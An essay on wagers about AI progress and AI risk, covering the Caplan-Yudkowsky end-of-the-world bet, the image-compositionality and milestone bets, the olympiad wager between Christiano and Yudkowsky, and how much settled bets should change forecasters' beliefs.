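Someone who expects AI to kill everyone cannot collect after winning. Caplan's *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* describes a bet that avoids this problem by having the optimist pay first. In early 2017, Caplan sent Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if biological humans are still living on the surface of the Earth then. Yudkowsky insisted that the announcement mention his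 strong preference for the world to survive. He said he was trying to exploit Caplan's record of never having lost a bet.

It looks as if Yudkowsky must have thought doom at least 50 per cent likely, but that ignores interest. Suppose someone receives $100 now and repays $200 in five years if the world is intact, and let *d* be the chance that it is not. On average he repays (1 − *d*) × $200. With no interest, the terms are fair when this equals $100, so *d* is 50 per cent. At 5 per cent interest a year, $100 now is worth as much as $127.63 in five years, and the terms are fair when

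(1 − *d*) × 200 = 127.63,

which makes *d* about 36 per cent. The same contract is therefore fair at a 50 per cent chance of doom for one person and at 36 per cent for another, only because they value money now differently. Nobody can read the belief off the terms alone.

The effect is larger over the thirteen years of the real bet. If the interest rate after inflation is 2 per cent, the terms are fair to someone who puts the chance of doom at about 35 per cent. If the rate is 5 per cent, they are fair to someone who puts it at about 6 per cent, and at a rate of 5.5 per cent someone with no fear of AI could accept them. Caplan says he regards it primarily as a bet that real interest rates will stay below 5.5 per cent. So Yudkowsky's acceptance is weak evidence of how likely he thought doom was, though he has explained at length elsewhere that he thinks it very likely.

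In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) reports that nobody else tried to make this bet with him for nine years, until Greg Colburn did. Colburn received $250 and will owe $500, adjusted for inflation, on the same date in 2030, less than four years later. At 5 per cent interest, he needs to think doom about 40 per cent likely to expect to break even. As a loan, it costs him more than 19 per cent a year after inflation. Few people would borrow on those terms unless they urgently needed $250 or really feared AI, so his acceptance is better evidence of belief than Yudkowsky's.

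The person who expects doom gains from the bet only if he spends the $100 before the world ends. The optimist has to consider whether the other side will repay. In the five-year example at 5 per cent interest, an optimist who sees a one in five chance of default should accept only if he puts the chance of doom below about 20 per cent. Someone who declines to lend to a stranger on these terms may simply doubt that the stranger will repay.

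Ordinary investments don't solve the problem either. Strange Loop Canon's *Betting on AI risk* mentions people who say they acted on their beliefs by buying Nvidia shares and got rich. Those shares pay if AI becomes valuable, which many optimists also expect, and their owners can't benefit from them if AI kills them.

Caplan adds that he has never met an AI doomer who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy his last years, and he thinks anyone who took the view seriously would do so. The argument has some force against a person who is nearly certain of doom by a particular date. But someone who puts the chance of doom by 2030 at 30 per cent still has a 70 per cent chance of having to live with the debt, and banks lend mostly to people who can show that they will repay. Such a person may also prefer to spend their money and time on preventing the disaster. To find out what people really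 think, Cowen advises looking at whom they married, how much they spend and what they do with their time. By that standard, Yudkowsky's two decades of work on the danger are far better evidence of his sincerity than the $100 he took from Caplan.

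## Does winning a bet show that the AI has the ability in dispute?

Alexander and Vitor bet on five pictures in an argument about an ability, compositionality. Even with sincere bettors and a fair judge, a bet may show little about an ability if the tasks measure that ability poorly. Psychologists call this a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its users say it measures. A French exam that always asks for the same twenty phrases has low construct validity, because a student can pass by memorising them.

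When Marcus attacked the bet in September 2022, he compared image generators to Clever Hans, a horse that became famous in 1904 for doing arithmetic. Asked for 12 plus 13, Hans stamped 25 times. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst eventually showed that Hans was watching his trainer, who knew the answer and tensed when the count reached it. The trainer was honest, but Hans got the correct answers by reading him rather than by doing arithmetic. Marcus suspected that image generators also got the right result in a way that would fail on other tasks.

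### Marcus's objections

In 2022 Marcus objected mainly to the statistics. Alexander had made up five prompts himself, allowed ten tries at each, tested several models and celebrated the one that did best. Marcus thought he should have used Winoground, a set of 1,600 items in which a program has to match two pictures with two captions. The captions contain the same words in a different order, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". People got about 90 per cent right, and no model the researchers tested did much better than chance. Winoground would have been a firmer test, but of matching pictures to captions rather than drawing pictures from them.

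Marcus also compared the bet to flipping a penny five times. A fair coin has a 1 in 32 chance of landing heads every time, so five heads don't prove that the coin is rigged. But the comparison overstates the role of luck, because a program's chance of putting a key in a raven's mouth by accident is lower than one half. DALL-E 2 had failed all five prompts. Luck is therefore a weak explanation for a model passing them all. A stronger explanation is that the model has learned to draw these scenes, or very similar ones, without a general grasp of how descriptions fit together.

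This became Marcus's main point in July 2025, after Alexander had won. Alexander's victory post on Astral Codex Ten began by calling the wager a bet that AI would "master image compositionality" by June 2025. The terms had only required three correct scenes out of five, and Marcus said that inferring mastery from success on some prompts was a textbook fallacy. He was right that "master" overstated what the bet required. Alexander had been more careful in September 2022, when he wrote on the same blog that he did not claim Imagen had fully mastered compositionality.

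Marcus then raised the problem of contamination, where a model can pass a test from memory because the test items were in its training data. Alexander's five prompts had been on a popular blog for three years. A company could also hire people to make extra training pictures for any weakness that critics had made famous.

To show that the weakness remained, Marcus asked ChatGPT 4o, the model that had won the bet, to draw five characters on a stage. He wanted, from left to right, a person with one arm, a five-legged dog, a three-headed bear, a child holding a donkey and a doctor with a bicycle without wheels. The model failed four times in a row. In the first picture, the person had both arms, the bear had two heads and the bicycle had a wheel. Marcus wrote that he found half a dozen clear failures in less than an hour.

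His co-author Ernest Davis ran a more systematic test the same week. Davis (2025), in *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications*, returned to 17 prompts that he and Marcus had first used in 2022, such as a rabbit with four ears and a violin with no bridge. He gave the model three tries at each and told it what was wrong after each failure. ChatGPT had failed on 11 of the 17 in November 2024. In July 2025 it still failed on only four of those 11, an improvement Davis called very substantial. The model also failed on the one new prompt he added, for a bicycle with both pedals visible, but he had thought of that prompt because the model had just had trouble with pedals.

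### Alexander's replies

Alexander answered on Astral Codex Ten that his post had already dealt with everything except contamination. In it, he had included the failed fox picture and admitted that he couldn't prove his explanation for it. On contamination, he said it was trivial to show that the model succeeded on other prompts that were about as difficult.

One of his readers had tried this. He altered one of Marcus's old examples to ask for a purple sphere on a red prism-shaped block on a blue cube, with a white cylinder nearby, and got a correct picture. He also got a good picture of a horse riding a cowboy. But the model made many errors when he asked for a woman writing with her left hand and wearing a watch that showed 3:20. He was using the free version of ChatGPT and later admitted he wasn't sure which model had answered him.

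New prompts of equal difficulty are the right check for memorisation, because a model that had only memorised the five scenes would fail them. Marcus's stage scene is new, but it is also much harder than anything in the bet, with five figures in a fixed order and something abnormal about each. If a model passed the bet's prompts and failed this one, nobody could tell whether it failed because the scene was new or because it was harder. In an earlier version of this dispute, a participant in the forum discussion *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* guessed that OpenAI does not deliberately train on its critics' examples, but agreed that different examples of a similar kind would be more trustworthy evidence.

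So Alexander has the stronger argument about memorisation, although his evidence was informal. Marcus's broader worry, that training can target a whole type of prompt, is harder to dismiss. For *UniEvo-VL* (2026), researchers wrote 50,000 practice prompts to prepare a model for GenEval2, a test of compositional drawing, and kept the 800 official prompts out of the training. This is fair practice, and a model that then passes the official prompts has learned something general, but it may not have learned to draw other things people might describe.

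### Image models on newer tests

Prompts like those in the bet are no longer much of a challenge. GenEval, an automatic test from 2023, covers objects, colours, counts and positions. The best score on it has risen from 0.61 to about 0.90, and researchers have turned to harder sets. In *Look Back to Move Forward* (2026), a system that could generate or edit a picture up to five times per prompt scored 84.3 out of 100 on GenEval2.

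Two other tests from 2026 show how much a model's score depends on who chooses the prompts. In *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on the Image Description Prompts*, Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and Rashad (2026) had a language model pick the 48 most complicated descriptions from about 7,000 captioned photographs. Google's Nano Banana Pro scored 84.8 out of 100, with credit for partly correct pictures. In *GenOlympiad*, Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026) used AI to help write 801 new prompts, each with at least one requirement they expected to be very hard. Nano Banana Pro scored 40.0 on these, again with partial credit. It met every hard requirement in only 23.9 per cent of the pictures they could score, and it was still the best image model they tested. GPT-Image-1, the version of ChatGPT 4o's image generator that OpenAI sells to developers, did so in 5.2 per cent.

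Both teams looked for hard prompts, but someone who saw only one team's results would judge the model very differently from someone who saw only the other's. The captions describe scenes that somebody had photographed, whereas one GenOlympiad prompt asks for 23 dice that add up to 131, and another asks for a compass on a boat with its needle pointing at the setting sun. The outcome of a bet on "hard compositional prompts" in 2026 would depend largely on which of these sets the bettors used.

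The dice also raise the question of which ability GenOlympiad measures. A person who drew 23 dice with the wrong total would have made a mistake in arithmetic. When Hu and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rewrite the prompts before an OpenAI image model drew the pictures, the share of fully correct pictures rose from 14.9 to 33.0 per cent. It rose from 6.5 to 55.8 per cent on prompts that need a calculation, but fell from 18.4 to 12.5 per cent on spatial and three-dimensional reasoning. Much of the difficulty of the calculation prompts apparently lay in working out what to draw.

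After Alexander's victory, Marcus proposed a new bet. He predicted that at the end of 2027 people would still easily find clear failures of compositionality, which he attributed to built-in limits of large language models. With fifteen months to go, the prediction looks good, since the best image model fails about three of every four GenOlympiad prompts. His explanation looks weaker, because image generators do much better when a language model plans the picture.

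### Ten tries at each picture

Vitor soon thought the rule was too lenient, because a prompt passed even if only one of its ten images was correct. Marcus remarked that no schoolchild gets ten tries at every exam question.

Suppose a model gets each scene right in one image out of ten, so most of its pictures are wrong. The chance that all ten images fail is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

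1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

The model needs at least three such successes in five prompts to win the bet, and it has about a 77 per cent chance of getting them. With one image per prompt, the chance would be about 0.9 per cent. The table gives the same calculation for better and worse models.

| Share of images that are right | Chance of winning with ten images per prompt | Chance of winning with one image per prompt |
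|---|---|---|
| 5% | 32% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 77% | 0.9% |
| 30% | over 99.9% | 16% |
| 50% | almost 100% | 50% |
| 80% | almost 100% | 94% |

These figures assume that all five prompts are equally hard for a model and that its ten images for each prompt succeed or fail independently. When Surge AI's raters graded DALL-E 3, they approved 11 of its 50 images, or 22 per cent. A model that got 22 per cent right on every prompt would have won more than 99 times in 100. DALL-E 3 lost because nine of its correct images were for the cat prompt and two were for the farmer prompt, while it got none right for the other three, including the raven with the key. Having ten tries helps a model only with scenes it can sometimes draw correctly.

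The rule did not provide what the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo calls a severe test, one that a claim would probably fail if it were false. In *Severity and Adversarial Collaborations (i)*, Mayo quotes a 2025 article by Ceci, Clark, Jussim and Williams, who say scientists should accept a claim only after it survives tests "designed to find its flaws". They recommend adversarial collaboration because each side will look hard for weaknesses in the other's predictions.

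A model that draws such scenes correctly only one time in ten would pass the bet's test 77 per cent of the time, so the bet is not a severe test of the claim that a model usually draws them correctly. A test with one image per prompt would be severe, because the same model would pass it less than 1 per cent of the time. But severity depends on the claim, and the bet's rule is reasonable for the claim that a model can supply one usable picture in ten. Alexander first wanted stained-glass designs, and a person who can choose the best of ten drafts may care only whether one of them is right.

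ChatGPT 4o did far better than the terms required. It got all five scenes right on the first try, which a model with a 50 per cent success rate would do only about 3 per cent of the time. This is good evidence that 4o usually drew these particular scenes correctly. It is no evidence against memorisation, because a model that had memorised the scenes would also have scored five out of five.

### Barnett and Besiroglu bet on seven milestones

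Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, who both forecast AI progress, ran into similar problems with a much broader set of tasks. In April 2022 a forum post gave a chance of over 30 per cent that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years, and called on the leaders of the effective altruism movement to act. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, Barnett and Besiroglu replied that this estimate was strongly overstated and offered to bet up to $1,000 against it.

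They listed seven milestones and bet that AI would reach no more than one of them. They offered even odds for a deadline of 1 January 2026. For 1 January 2030, the other side had to risk three dollars to win one. Later in the year of the offer, Barnett criticised nearly every item on the list.

| Milestone | Barnett's later view |
|---|---|
| Over 80% in every subject of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam | Guessing gives 25%, so 80% does not show great competence |
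| A single training run with over 10³⁰ calculations, or $1 billion of computing | The existing trend, if it continued, would pass this before 2026 |
| Over 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator | About 80% of the problems are routine |
| Over 80% of the hardest APPS programming problems, first answer only | A wrong program can pass the tests |
| A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | The medal may be easier to win than he had been told |
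| A robot that handles the dishes reliably, nearly as fast as a person | He still thought they were right about this |
| Tesla's self-driving software makes fewer than one major mistake in 100,000 miles | Most people drive further than this in a lifetime |

In some ways they drafted these terms better than Alexander and Vitor drafted theirs. For the programming problems, they ruled out choosing the best of several answers. They also excluded any result where test items had been in the training data. They specified how to estimate the cost of a training run and which study would set the human speed for dishes.

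Two people accepted. Tomás B. bet $500 against their $500 for 2026, and Nathan Helm-Burger bet $1,500 against their $500 for 2030. When Barnett announced the bets, he said he expected to lose the 2030 one. At those odds he needed only a 25 per cent chance of winning to break even.

Barnett's confidence fell within months. In the summer of 2022 Google's Minerva got more than half of the MATH problems right, against an earlier record of 6.9 per cent. Barnett then downloaded the problems and read them for the first time. He found many so simple that an ordinary algebra program could solve them, and learned that the earlier record belonged to a version of GPT-2, a small and dated model. He concluded that MATH was surprisingly easy, rather than that language models were surprisingly good at mathematics. One reader disagreed and offered a second bet on a better test. Barnett declined, saying he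 had been too careless the first time.

In December, Barnett wrote in *Updating my AI timelines* that his views had changed substantially. He conceded on 16 March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4. Besiroglu conceded in December 2023, and both paid. When Barnett conceded, nobody had shown that any milestone had been reached. GPT-4 averaged 86.4 per cent on MMLU, but the terms required 80 per cent in each of the benchmark's 57 subjects. Barnett wrote that he hadn't lost yet but very likely would, and that he didn't look forward to years of people declaring victory early.

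Later events seem to have justified the concessions. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced gold-medal scores on the 2025 olympiad problems. Looking back after three years, a forum member counted all the benchmark and mathematics milestones as reached, but not the robot or self-driving car ones. Two milestones were enough to win the bet against Barnett and Besiroglu. The count is informal because the bettors had already settled, so nobody had to check each result against the detailed terms.

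The rule on contamination would have been difficult to apply. A reader pointed to a study in which models did worse on MATH when researchers changed the problems, and took this as significant evidence that the originals had been in the training data. Another replied that changing the numbers can make a problem harder, since its author usually picks numbers that work out neatly, and that the researchers should also have tested the new versions on people. He mentioned a fairer comparison, in which the company Scale AI wrote new school arithmetic problems and took great care to match the difficulty of a well-known older set. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models did almost as well on the new problems, but several Chinese models and the French company Mistral's did noticeably worse.

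### Milestones and AGI

Barnett explained the loss in a comment on Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*. He said his timelines had been "simply too long" and that he hadn't thought carefully about the milestones. Extending past trends would have shown him that he would lose unless progress slowed a great deal.

Only the first of these mistakes concerns AGI, and the bet can't distinguish it from the second. Barnett and Besiroglu chose tasks they thought would be trivial for an AGI, so they expected anyone who believed AGI was close to expect the milestones soon. Reaching only one milestone by 2026 would have counted against the alarmed post. But reaching two doesn't show that the post was right, because AI can do that without being anywhere near AGI. In Mayo's terms, the bet was not a severe test of the claim that AGI was imminent, since steady progress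 on exams was enough to pass it even if the claim was false.

Not everyone accepted that AGI would need all seven skills. The alarmed post argued that an AI could become dangerous by writing software extremely well, even if its understanding of the physical world stayed at about its 2022 level. On that view, a robot's continued failure to put the dishes away is weak evidence about the danger.

Some readers nevertheless drew the strong conclusion. One told Barnett that he should now expect AGI between 2025 and 2029, as the post had implied. Another wrote years later that the post had been right and that those who disagreed had lost their bets. Barnett told the first reader that his median date for AGI had moved from about 2030 to 2025 if the term meant scoring very highly on college exams, and from about 2070 to 2047 if it meant transforming the human condition. He put the second date later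 because regulation, war and other setbacks could delay the effects of impressive software.

Barnett had said much the same before he lost, so this was not an excuse invented afterwards. In the original discussion he wrote that AI would pass each of the benchmarks well before it reached AGI. But that view exposes a fault in the bet's design, because it meant his opponents could win without showing that what they believed was true. He could lose $500 and still keep most of his view about when AI would transform the world.

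### Repairs and their costs

A bet measures an ability better if the opponent writes the tasks and keeps them secret until the test. The model can't have memorised unpublished prompts, and the person betting on its success doesn't choose them. However, the opponent can ask for something absurdly difficult, and Marcus's stage scene shows how easily a clever critic can do so. The two sides would have to agree on limits first, such as three objects and two unusual relations per prompt, and have a third person reject any prompt that exceeded them. They can use each task only once, because the company that runs the model receives a copy of it.

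Allowing one attempt per task removes most of the help from luck, but it also makes five prompts too few. A model that draws half of such scenes correctly would win a three-out-of-five bet half the time. If the bettors used twenty prompts and required twelve passes, that model would win about 25 per cent of the time, and one that draws 80 per cent of scenes correctly would win about 99 per cent of the time. This takes twenty images instead of the original bet's fifty, though somebody has to write fifteen more prompts. The bettors also have to define an attempt, because the system in *Look Back to Move Forward* can make several drafts before it submits one. That seems fair as long as the program picks the picture without help from a person who hopes it will pass.

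Raters who don't know which side a result helps, and who describe a picture before they see its prompt, are less likely to mistake a vague shape for the bell the prompt asked for. But human raters cost money, disagree with each other, and may reject a picture because its prompt is ambiguous. Automatic graders are cheaper but have their own faults. *EPIC* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 rechecked 227 images that GenEval's grader had marked wrong and judged 190 of them right. Hu and colleagues drop a picture from the score when their grader can't locate the objects in it, which avoids bad guesses but may also remove some of the messiest pictures. Abdoli and colleagues use one model to write the marking criteria and another to apply them, so that no model grades by its own rules.

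A human baseline helps in interpreting a model's failure. People scored 90 per cent on Winoground, so the task was easy for them, and a model that scored near chance was missing something that people have. Davis had no such figure for drawing bicycles, and many people who try to draw one from memory put the chain or the frame in the wrong place. Bettors who want a baseline for drawing must decide whether to compare the model with ordinary people, many of whom it would beat easily, or with professional illustrators. Hiring illustrators to draw five pictures would cost more than the $100 that Alexander and Vitor had at stake.

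## How much should one settled bet change anyone's mind?

A bystander who hears that somebody has won a bet on AI needs to know how probable the result was on the winner's view and how probable it was on the loser's. The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second. Bayes' rule, named after the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, turns it into a change of opinion:

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio.

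The odds are how many times more credible the bystander finds one view than the other. Suppose she finds a sceptic three times as credible as an optimist. The optimist gives a program a 60 per cent chance of passing a test, and the sceptic gives it 20 per cent. If the program passes, the likelihood ratio is 60 to 20, or three to one, in the optimist's favour, so she should now find the two equally credible. If it fails, the ratio is 80 to 40, or two to one, in the sceptic's favour, so her odds on the sceptic should double to six to one. A result that both sides thought equally likely should not change her odds, however spectacular it is.

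Most bets don't include the probabilities this calculation needs. Even stakes, like those between Alexander and Vitor, show only which side of 50 per cent each man was on. If Alexander put his chance of winning at 51 per cent and Vitor put it at 49, Alexander's win favours his view by a factor of only 1.04. If they put it at 90 and 10, the factor is nine.

### The olympiad wager

Christiano and Yudkowsky's long search for a bet produced one, on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students. The stake was credit for having been right, and both gave probabilities. In February 2022, in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) gave a probability of less than 8 per cent that an AI built before the contest would reach a gold medal in any year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky had said at least 16 per cent, which Christiano treated as exactly 16 after emailing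 him.

Yudkowsky and Christiano took their conditions from the IMO Grand Challenge, but Yudkowsky objected to its requirement that the program be open-source, since a program could have the ability without meeting it. Christiano later explained how he would judge the 2025 contest in a comment on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. His rules omit the open-source requirement but are stricter than most bettors' in other ways. Only complete solutions count. The program may draft many proofs but must choose one itself, and nobody may adjust it after seeing the problems.

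In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced a gold-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad (Luong and Lockhart, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*; OpenAI's announcement is reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, 2025).

| Christiano's condition | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Enough complete solutions for gold | Five of six, 35 points out of 42 | Five of six, 35 points out of 42 |
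| Defensible grading | By the olympiad's own coordinators | By three former medallists, who had to agree |
| Four and a half hours a day | Yes, according to the company | Yes, according to the company |
| Built beforehand and not adjusted | Not independently checked | Not independently checked |

Both programs scored 35, exactly the cut-off for gold that year. The olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed Google's score, but he told Scientific American (*AI Took on the Math Olympiad*) that his organisation could not validate the methods, the amount of computing or the absence of human help. The evidence for the answers is therefore much better than the evidence about how the programs produced them. Christiano had said in advance that he would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible, and would give the benefit of the doubt to any attempt made within a week of the contest.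 Both announcements came within that week, and according to a comment under his original post, he confirmed that he had lost the bet.

The terms of the bet left the deadline ambiguous. Yudkowsky had spoken of the ability existing "by end of 2025", while Christiano meant the contest in July. If a program had first solved the problems in November, each man could have believed he had won, but the result came early enough to count under both readings.

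On the stated figures, Yudkowsky gave the gold twice the probability that Christiano did, 16 per cent against 8. Someone who had found the two equally credible should now favour Yudkowsky by two to one, a probability of 67 per cent. Someone who had favoured Christiano by four to one should still favour him by two to one.

Christiano measured this in bits, where one bit is a factor of two. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 92 / 84, or about 1.1 in his favour, which is an eighth of a bit. His opponent could gain eight times as much, but Christiano put his own chance of the smaller gain at 92 per cent. He was still uneasy about the imbalance and would have preferred a position closer to even.

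The same result can be used to score everyone else who gave a probability. One reader of Christiano's post had said 30 per cent, so the result favours that reader over Yudkowsky by a factor of nearly two and over Christiano by almost four. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the superforecasters, people with proven records of accurate prediction, gave the outcome only 2.3 per cent in a large forecasting tournament later in 2022. If the two questions were close enough to compare, Christiano beat the superforecasters by a factor of three and a half, though he lost to Yudkowsky by a factor of two.

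### What the gold medal showed

A settled bet can affect both a forecaster's credit and expectations about the future of AI, and Christiano had written down his views on both before the result. He expected a gold to raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to about 40 per cent, which doubles the odds from 1:3 to 2:3. To be consistent, he had to think a gold twice as likely if transformative AI arrives by 2040 as if it does not. Given his overall probability of 8 per cent for a gold, this works out at 12.8 per cent if it arrives by then and 6.4 per cent if it does not. Four olympiads without a gold should then have lowered his 25 per cent to 23.7. He also expected a gold to raise his probability of a "hard takeoff", an abrupt jump in what AI can do, from 30 to 50 per cent.

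He also noted that he had never worked on automated theorem proving, so the bet mostly tested his intuition about someone else's field. He thought a gold would show little about whether trends can be extrapolated, because there was hardly any trend to start from, or about whether progress is smooth where investment is heavy, because few people had invested in theorem proving. Those questions were much closer to his disagreement with Yudkowsky, but the two had not found a bet on either.

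Christiano first wrote that an observer who had trusted both men equally should now give Yudkowsky twice the weight. A reader thought this was far too much and suggested a factor of about 1.05, because neither man seemed to have put much effort into the question. Christiano largely agreed and moved the sentence to a footnote. He said the bet compared a few hours of his thinking with a few hours of Yudkowsky's, while people want to know whose picture of AI is right.

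Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the gap between Christiano's 8 per cent and Yudkowsky's 16 per cent came from their general views of AI. Otherwise it came from how each happened to guess that day, and both views implied about 12 per cent. A gold then had a probability of 14 per cent on Yudkowsky's view and 10 per cent on Christiano's, so the factor by which it favours Yudkowsky's view falls from 2 to 1.4. The factor falls to the reader's 1.05 only if the chance that the gap reflected their general views is about 7 per cent. That chance seems too low for two people who had argued about AI for years, though a factor of 2 is surely too high for their whole outlook.

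Before the 2025 contest, Christiano wrote on Manifold that his first guess had been much lower, and that he had raised it within a week by looking at old problems and medal cut-offs. Since no AI had improved in that week, he thought this part of his error had little to do with forecasting AI. He called it a classic case of overestimating how hard tasks in one's own field are. But he also said that public progress in AI mathematics had been faster than he expected, near the 90th percentile of his expectations.

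Christiano had also given less than 4 per cent to an AI solving the hardest problem, and that forecast held up, since both programs failed problem 6, the hardest of 2025. A DeepMind system solved problem 6 in 2024, after days of computing, but by Christiano's rule for picking the hardest problem, that year's was problem 3, which the system failed. Because the hardest problem of 2025 stayed unsolved, *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* (2025) calls the outcome of the wager less than clear-cut. It describes the gold as surprising but not that important, and treats the companies' claim to have won it with general-purpose language models as much more impressive. Yudkowsky had given no probability for the hardest problem, so Christiano's gain on him there can't be calculated, but it would have been small. Even if Yudkowsky had said 8 per cent, the factor would have been 96 / 92, or 1.04.

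Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) is more dismissive of the medals. The American team's coach rates the difficulty of olympiad problems on a scale that goes up to about 50. The programs solved five problems rated from 5 to 25 and failed to solve the sixth, which was rated 50. Only one other olympiad since 2000 had as many as five problems rated 25 or below. In May, an earlier version of Google's system had already solved a problem rated 30. The programs could therefore be expected to solve the first five but not the sixth, and Epoch AI concluded that the gold showed better reliability but no clearly new ability. Marcus (2025), in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?*, added that the skills tested at the olympiad are far from the most important ones in original mathematics.

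Epoch AI's argument and Christiano's planned update are compatible because they start from different dates. Christiano was reasoning from what he knew in February 2022, when a gold medal looked unlikely. By July 2025 a DeepMind system had taken a silver, and Manifold's traders put the chance of gold at about 40 per cent just before OpenAI's announcement. Anyone who had followed the news had already made much of the update by then, and making the full update when the bet was settled would count the same evidence twice.

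### How many bets separate two forecasters

One bit is not much, so it is natural to ask how many bets would be enough. Take two people who forecast a long series of events. One says 70 per cent every time, the other says 60 per cent every time, and the first is right. Each event that happens multiplies the odds in her favour by 70 / 60, or 1.17. Each event that fails to happen multiplies them by 30 / 40, or 0.75. In a typical run of ten, seven happen and three do not, and the odds change by

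1.167⁷ × 0.75³ ≈ 1.24.

Ten bets are therefore weaker evidence than the single olympiad result was. Reaching odds of 20 to 1, a common standard for fairly strong evidence, takes about 14 such runs, or 140 bets. The table gives the same calculation for other pairs, including the two men's figures for the olympiad.

| Forecaster who is right says | The other says | Independent bets needed for 20 to 1 |
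|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 8 |
| 80% | 60% | 33 |
| 70% | 60% | 140 |
| 70% | 65% | 530 |
| 16% | 8% | 87 |
| 8% | 16% | 106 |

These figures are averages, and luck can change the result of any one series. After 140 bets on which the two forecasters give probabilities of 70 and 60 per cent, the better forecaster has only about an even chance of having reached odds of 20 to 1, and the worse forecaster has roughly a one in nine chance of being ahead. The AI Bookie column published one bet a year, and at that rate 140 bets would take until the 2160s.

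The table shows that fewer bets are needed to tell forecasters apart when they disagree sharply. Eight are enough to distinguish a forecaster who says 90 per cent from one who says 50, and some pairs of bettors on AI may be that far apart. But people who know the same facts often differ by ten points or less, and a handful of bets then gives almost no evidence about who forecasts better. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared superforecasters with subject experts on 38 questions that had been settled by mid-2025, and found the two groups about equally accurate overall. If one forecaster says 70 per cent and the other 60, even 38 independent questions would on average produce odds of only 2.3 to 1 in favour of the better forecaster.

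### Bets with a common cause

The outcomes of many bets on AI are linked because they depend on whether companies keep spending more on computing and research. If they do, programs get better at mathematics, programming and drawing in the same few years. If the money runs out, progress may slow in all three at once. The calculation leaves this out because it assumes that each bet is a separate test.

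Suppose an optimist is 70 per cent sure that this growth will continue, and a sceptic is 40 per cent sure. They agree about everything else, including that a typical milestone has a 90 per cent chance of being reached if growth continues and a 30 per cent chance if it stalls. The optimist's probability for any one milestone is then

0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 30% = 72%,

and by the same sum the sceptic's is 54 per cent. One success favours the optimist by 72 / 54, or 1.33. If AI reaches ten milestones out of ten and a bystander treats them as independent, she multiplies 1.33 by itself ten times and gets odds of nearly 18 to 1.

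The correct odds are 1.75 to 1 in the optimist's favour. Ten successes make it practically certain that growth continued, and the optimist gave that a 70% chance while the sceptic gave it 40%, a ratio of 1.75. Even a hundred more successes would not raise the odds above that, because both expected a run of successes if growth continued.

Besides the olympiad, the tournament asked about scores on three tests of language models: MATH, MMLU and QuALITY (which tests understanding of long texts). The models did much better than most people expected. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the experts had given the actual outcomes probabilities of 21.4, 25 and 43.5 per cent, and the superforecasters 9.3, 7.2 and 20.1 per cent. Multiplying the three ratios gives odds of about 17 to 1 in the experts' favour. But all three tests measured the same kind of program over the same period, so the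 unexpectedly fast improvement of language models probably explains most of all three results. The true odds must be much closer to those from a single question. The experts' lead on these tests also did not carry over to the tournament as a whole.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found the same dependence in people's forecasts. Those who expected human-level machine intelligence before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later. Epoch AI points out that the two predictions need not go together. Someone who thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to human-level AI may expect it to take decades and still predict that programs will soon do very well on them. Even many high scores would give that person no reason to change their mind, because they would have predicted those scores too.

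Sometimes several bets depend on the same event. An olympiad gold was also one of Barnett and Besiroglu's seven milestones, and *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* describes another bet on it, against Michael Vassar. The result from that weekend in July 2025 could therefore appear several times in a list of bets, although it was one piece of news.

Bettors can remove part of the common cause by betting on a comparison, such as Christiano's suggested race between the revenues of romantic chatbots and self-driving cars. Faster investment in AI would help both products, so the bet tests each side's beliefs about the products more than its beliefs about the general pace. A set of such comparisons would come closer to 140 separate tests than any set of milestones with deadlines. But it would provide little evidence about the general pace, which is what most people who bet on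 AI disagree about.

### Metal prices and chess

A bet's end date can decide it as easily as the facts can. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon challenged the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who had predicted that a growing population would run short of resources, to a bet. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose $200 worth each of copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten. Simon would pay the difference if the $1,000 basket cost more after ten years, allowing for inflation, and Ehrlich would pay if it cost less. The world's population grew by about 800 million over the decade, yet the basket became cheaper, and in October 1990 Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

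People still cite Simon's win as a refutation of Ehrlich's whole outlook. In 2010 the economists Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski found that Ehrlich would have won the same bet in about 61 per cent of the ten-year periods between 1900 and 2008. The investor Jeremy Grantham calculated that if the original bet had run until 2011, Simon would have lost on four of the five metals.

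Gale Pooley and Marian Tupy, who admire Simon, replied that a metal's price should be measured in the hours a person must work to buy it. Wages have grown faster than other prices, and Pooley and Tupy found that Simon would have won about 70 per cent of the ten-year periods by this measure. So the choice between two reasonable measures of price affected the outcome at least as much as the choice of decade.

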